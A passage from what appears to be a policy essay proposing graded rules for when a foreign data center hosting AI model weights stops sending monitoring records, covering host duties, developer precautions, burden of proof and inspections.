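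Under NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement, too, someone at the company will have to decide what to do when a customer's reports stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that a new compliance chief will answer to NVIDIA's chief executive and board. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to accept a good customer's excuse, so a duty to tell BIS when reports stop would be a useful check on the company.

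### A graded rule for a hosted data center

The most useful rule separates protective measures from penalties. The developer should be free to restrict access as soon as contact is lost, whoever caused it, because waiting for an explanation could mean losing the model. Penalties can wait until someone has established what happened.

For a site with weights in Abu Dhabi, the timetable might be:

| Time since the last message by any route | What the host must do | What the developer may do |
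|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | Answer a call from the developer | Check the other routes and its own equipment |
| 10 minutes | Start looking for the fault | Lock out administrators and block large transfers |
| 2 hours | Name a suspected cause and let staff read out the latest chain value, then again every 4 hours | Stop new sessions |
| 24 hours | Explain the gap in writing, with evidence that others can check | Suspend the service and hold back new weights and chips |
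| 72 hours | Admit inspectors to the recorder, if it hasn't already | Treat an unjustified refusal as deliberate |

The precautions in the right-hand column don't require a finding of fault, and automatic suspension can carry out many of them. The developer should restore access promptly once the recorder passes its checks, or the host will start to see every precaution as a punishment.

The developer should be able to inspect not only after long gaps but also after any gap in recording, any gap that coincides with a sensitive event, and a random share of the rest. If inspectors also visit when nothing has gone wrong, the host doesn't have to treat each visit as an accusation.

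#### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof should depend on what is missing and who controlled it:

- **The backlog arrives complete and matches the chain.** The developer closes the case unless it has other evidence. The host doesn't have to prove why the link failed, but the time counts toward its allowance for late records.
- **Records are missing and the fault was in the building.** The host has to explain the loss, because it controls the power, the cabling and the room. If it can't, it pays for the inspection and for replacing keys and equipment, and the developer can keep newer models out.
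- **Records are missing and the fault was in the recorder.** The developer supplied the recorder, so it has to show that someone interfered with it. The host must hand over the device undamaged for examination.
- **The developer wants to end the contract or claim the value of the model.** It has to show that the host acted deliberately, or that the host refused an inspection without a good reason.

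Refusing an inspection can stand in for proof of intent because an honest host is much less likely to be unable to admit inspectors than to lose a transmission. Suppose that an honest host would miss 1% of transmissions but would be unable to admit inspectors only once in 10,000 requests. In Dye's model, the option to inspect lowers the threshold below which scores are worth hiding from 9.1 to 1.0. The exact figures don't carry over to a data center, but the logic does. An honest host that has lost its records can still admit inspectors and has good reason to, so the developer can draw a much stronger conclusion from a refusal than from the original gap.

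A host may have a real reason to keep inspectors out, such as a fire or an air raid. It should then offer an alternative within a few days, such as bringing the recorder to an embassy or showing the room on a live video call. If it refuses every alternative, its excuse becomes less convincing.

#### When somebody else cut the link

Suppose that a ship's anchor cuts the cables and jamming blocks the satellite link for nine days. The host shouldn't lose its contract over that, and the nine days shouldn't count toward its allowance. Without this protection, a rival or a hostile state could ruin the relationship by damaging a cable. The host should qualify for it if it:

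1. reports the damage promptly and names the cable or carrier, so that the developer can compare its account with routing data and other customers' outages;
2. keeps the recorder powered for as long as its equipment allows;
3. lets the developer's staff reach the recorder when it is safe;
4. delivers the backlog once the link returns.

The protection should end soon after the link is repaired or the site becomes safe to visit. Otherwise, a host could use one attack to justify months of silence, which was the issue in dispute after the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

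The developer shouldn't excuse missing records from a recorder that still had power, since the host might have had someone else cut the connection so that it could deny involvement. If a missile destroyed the recorder, the developer shouldn't penalize the host for the loss, but it should plan its own security as though the model may have been stolen.

The developer should also have to produce its receipts, and pay for the inspection and the lost service if the fault is in its own collector. If the two sides can't agree on a cause, a technical panel they chose before the first gap can decide by a fixed deadline. Without a deadline, whichever side benefits from the restrictions could prolong the dispute.
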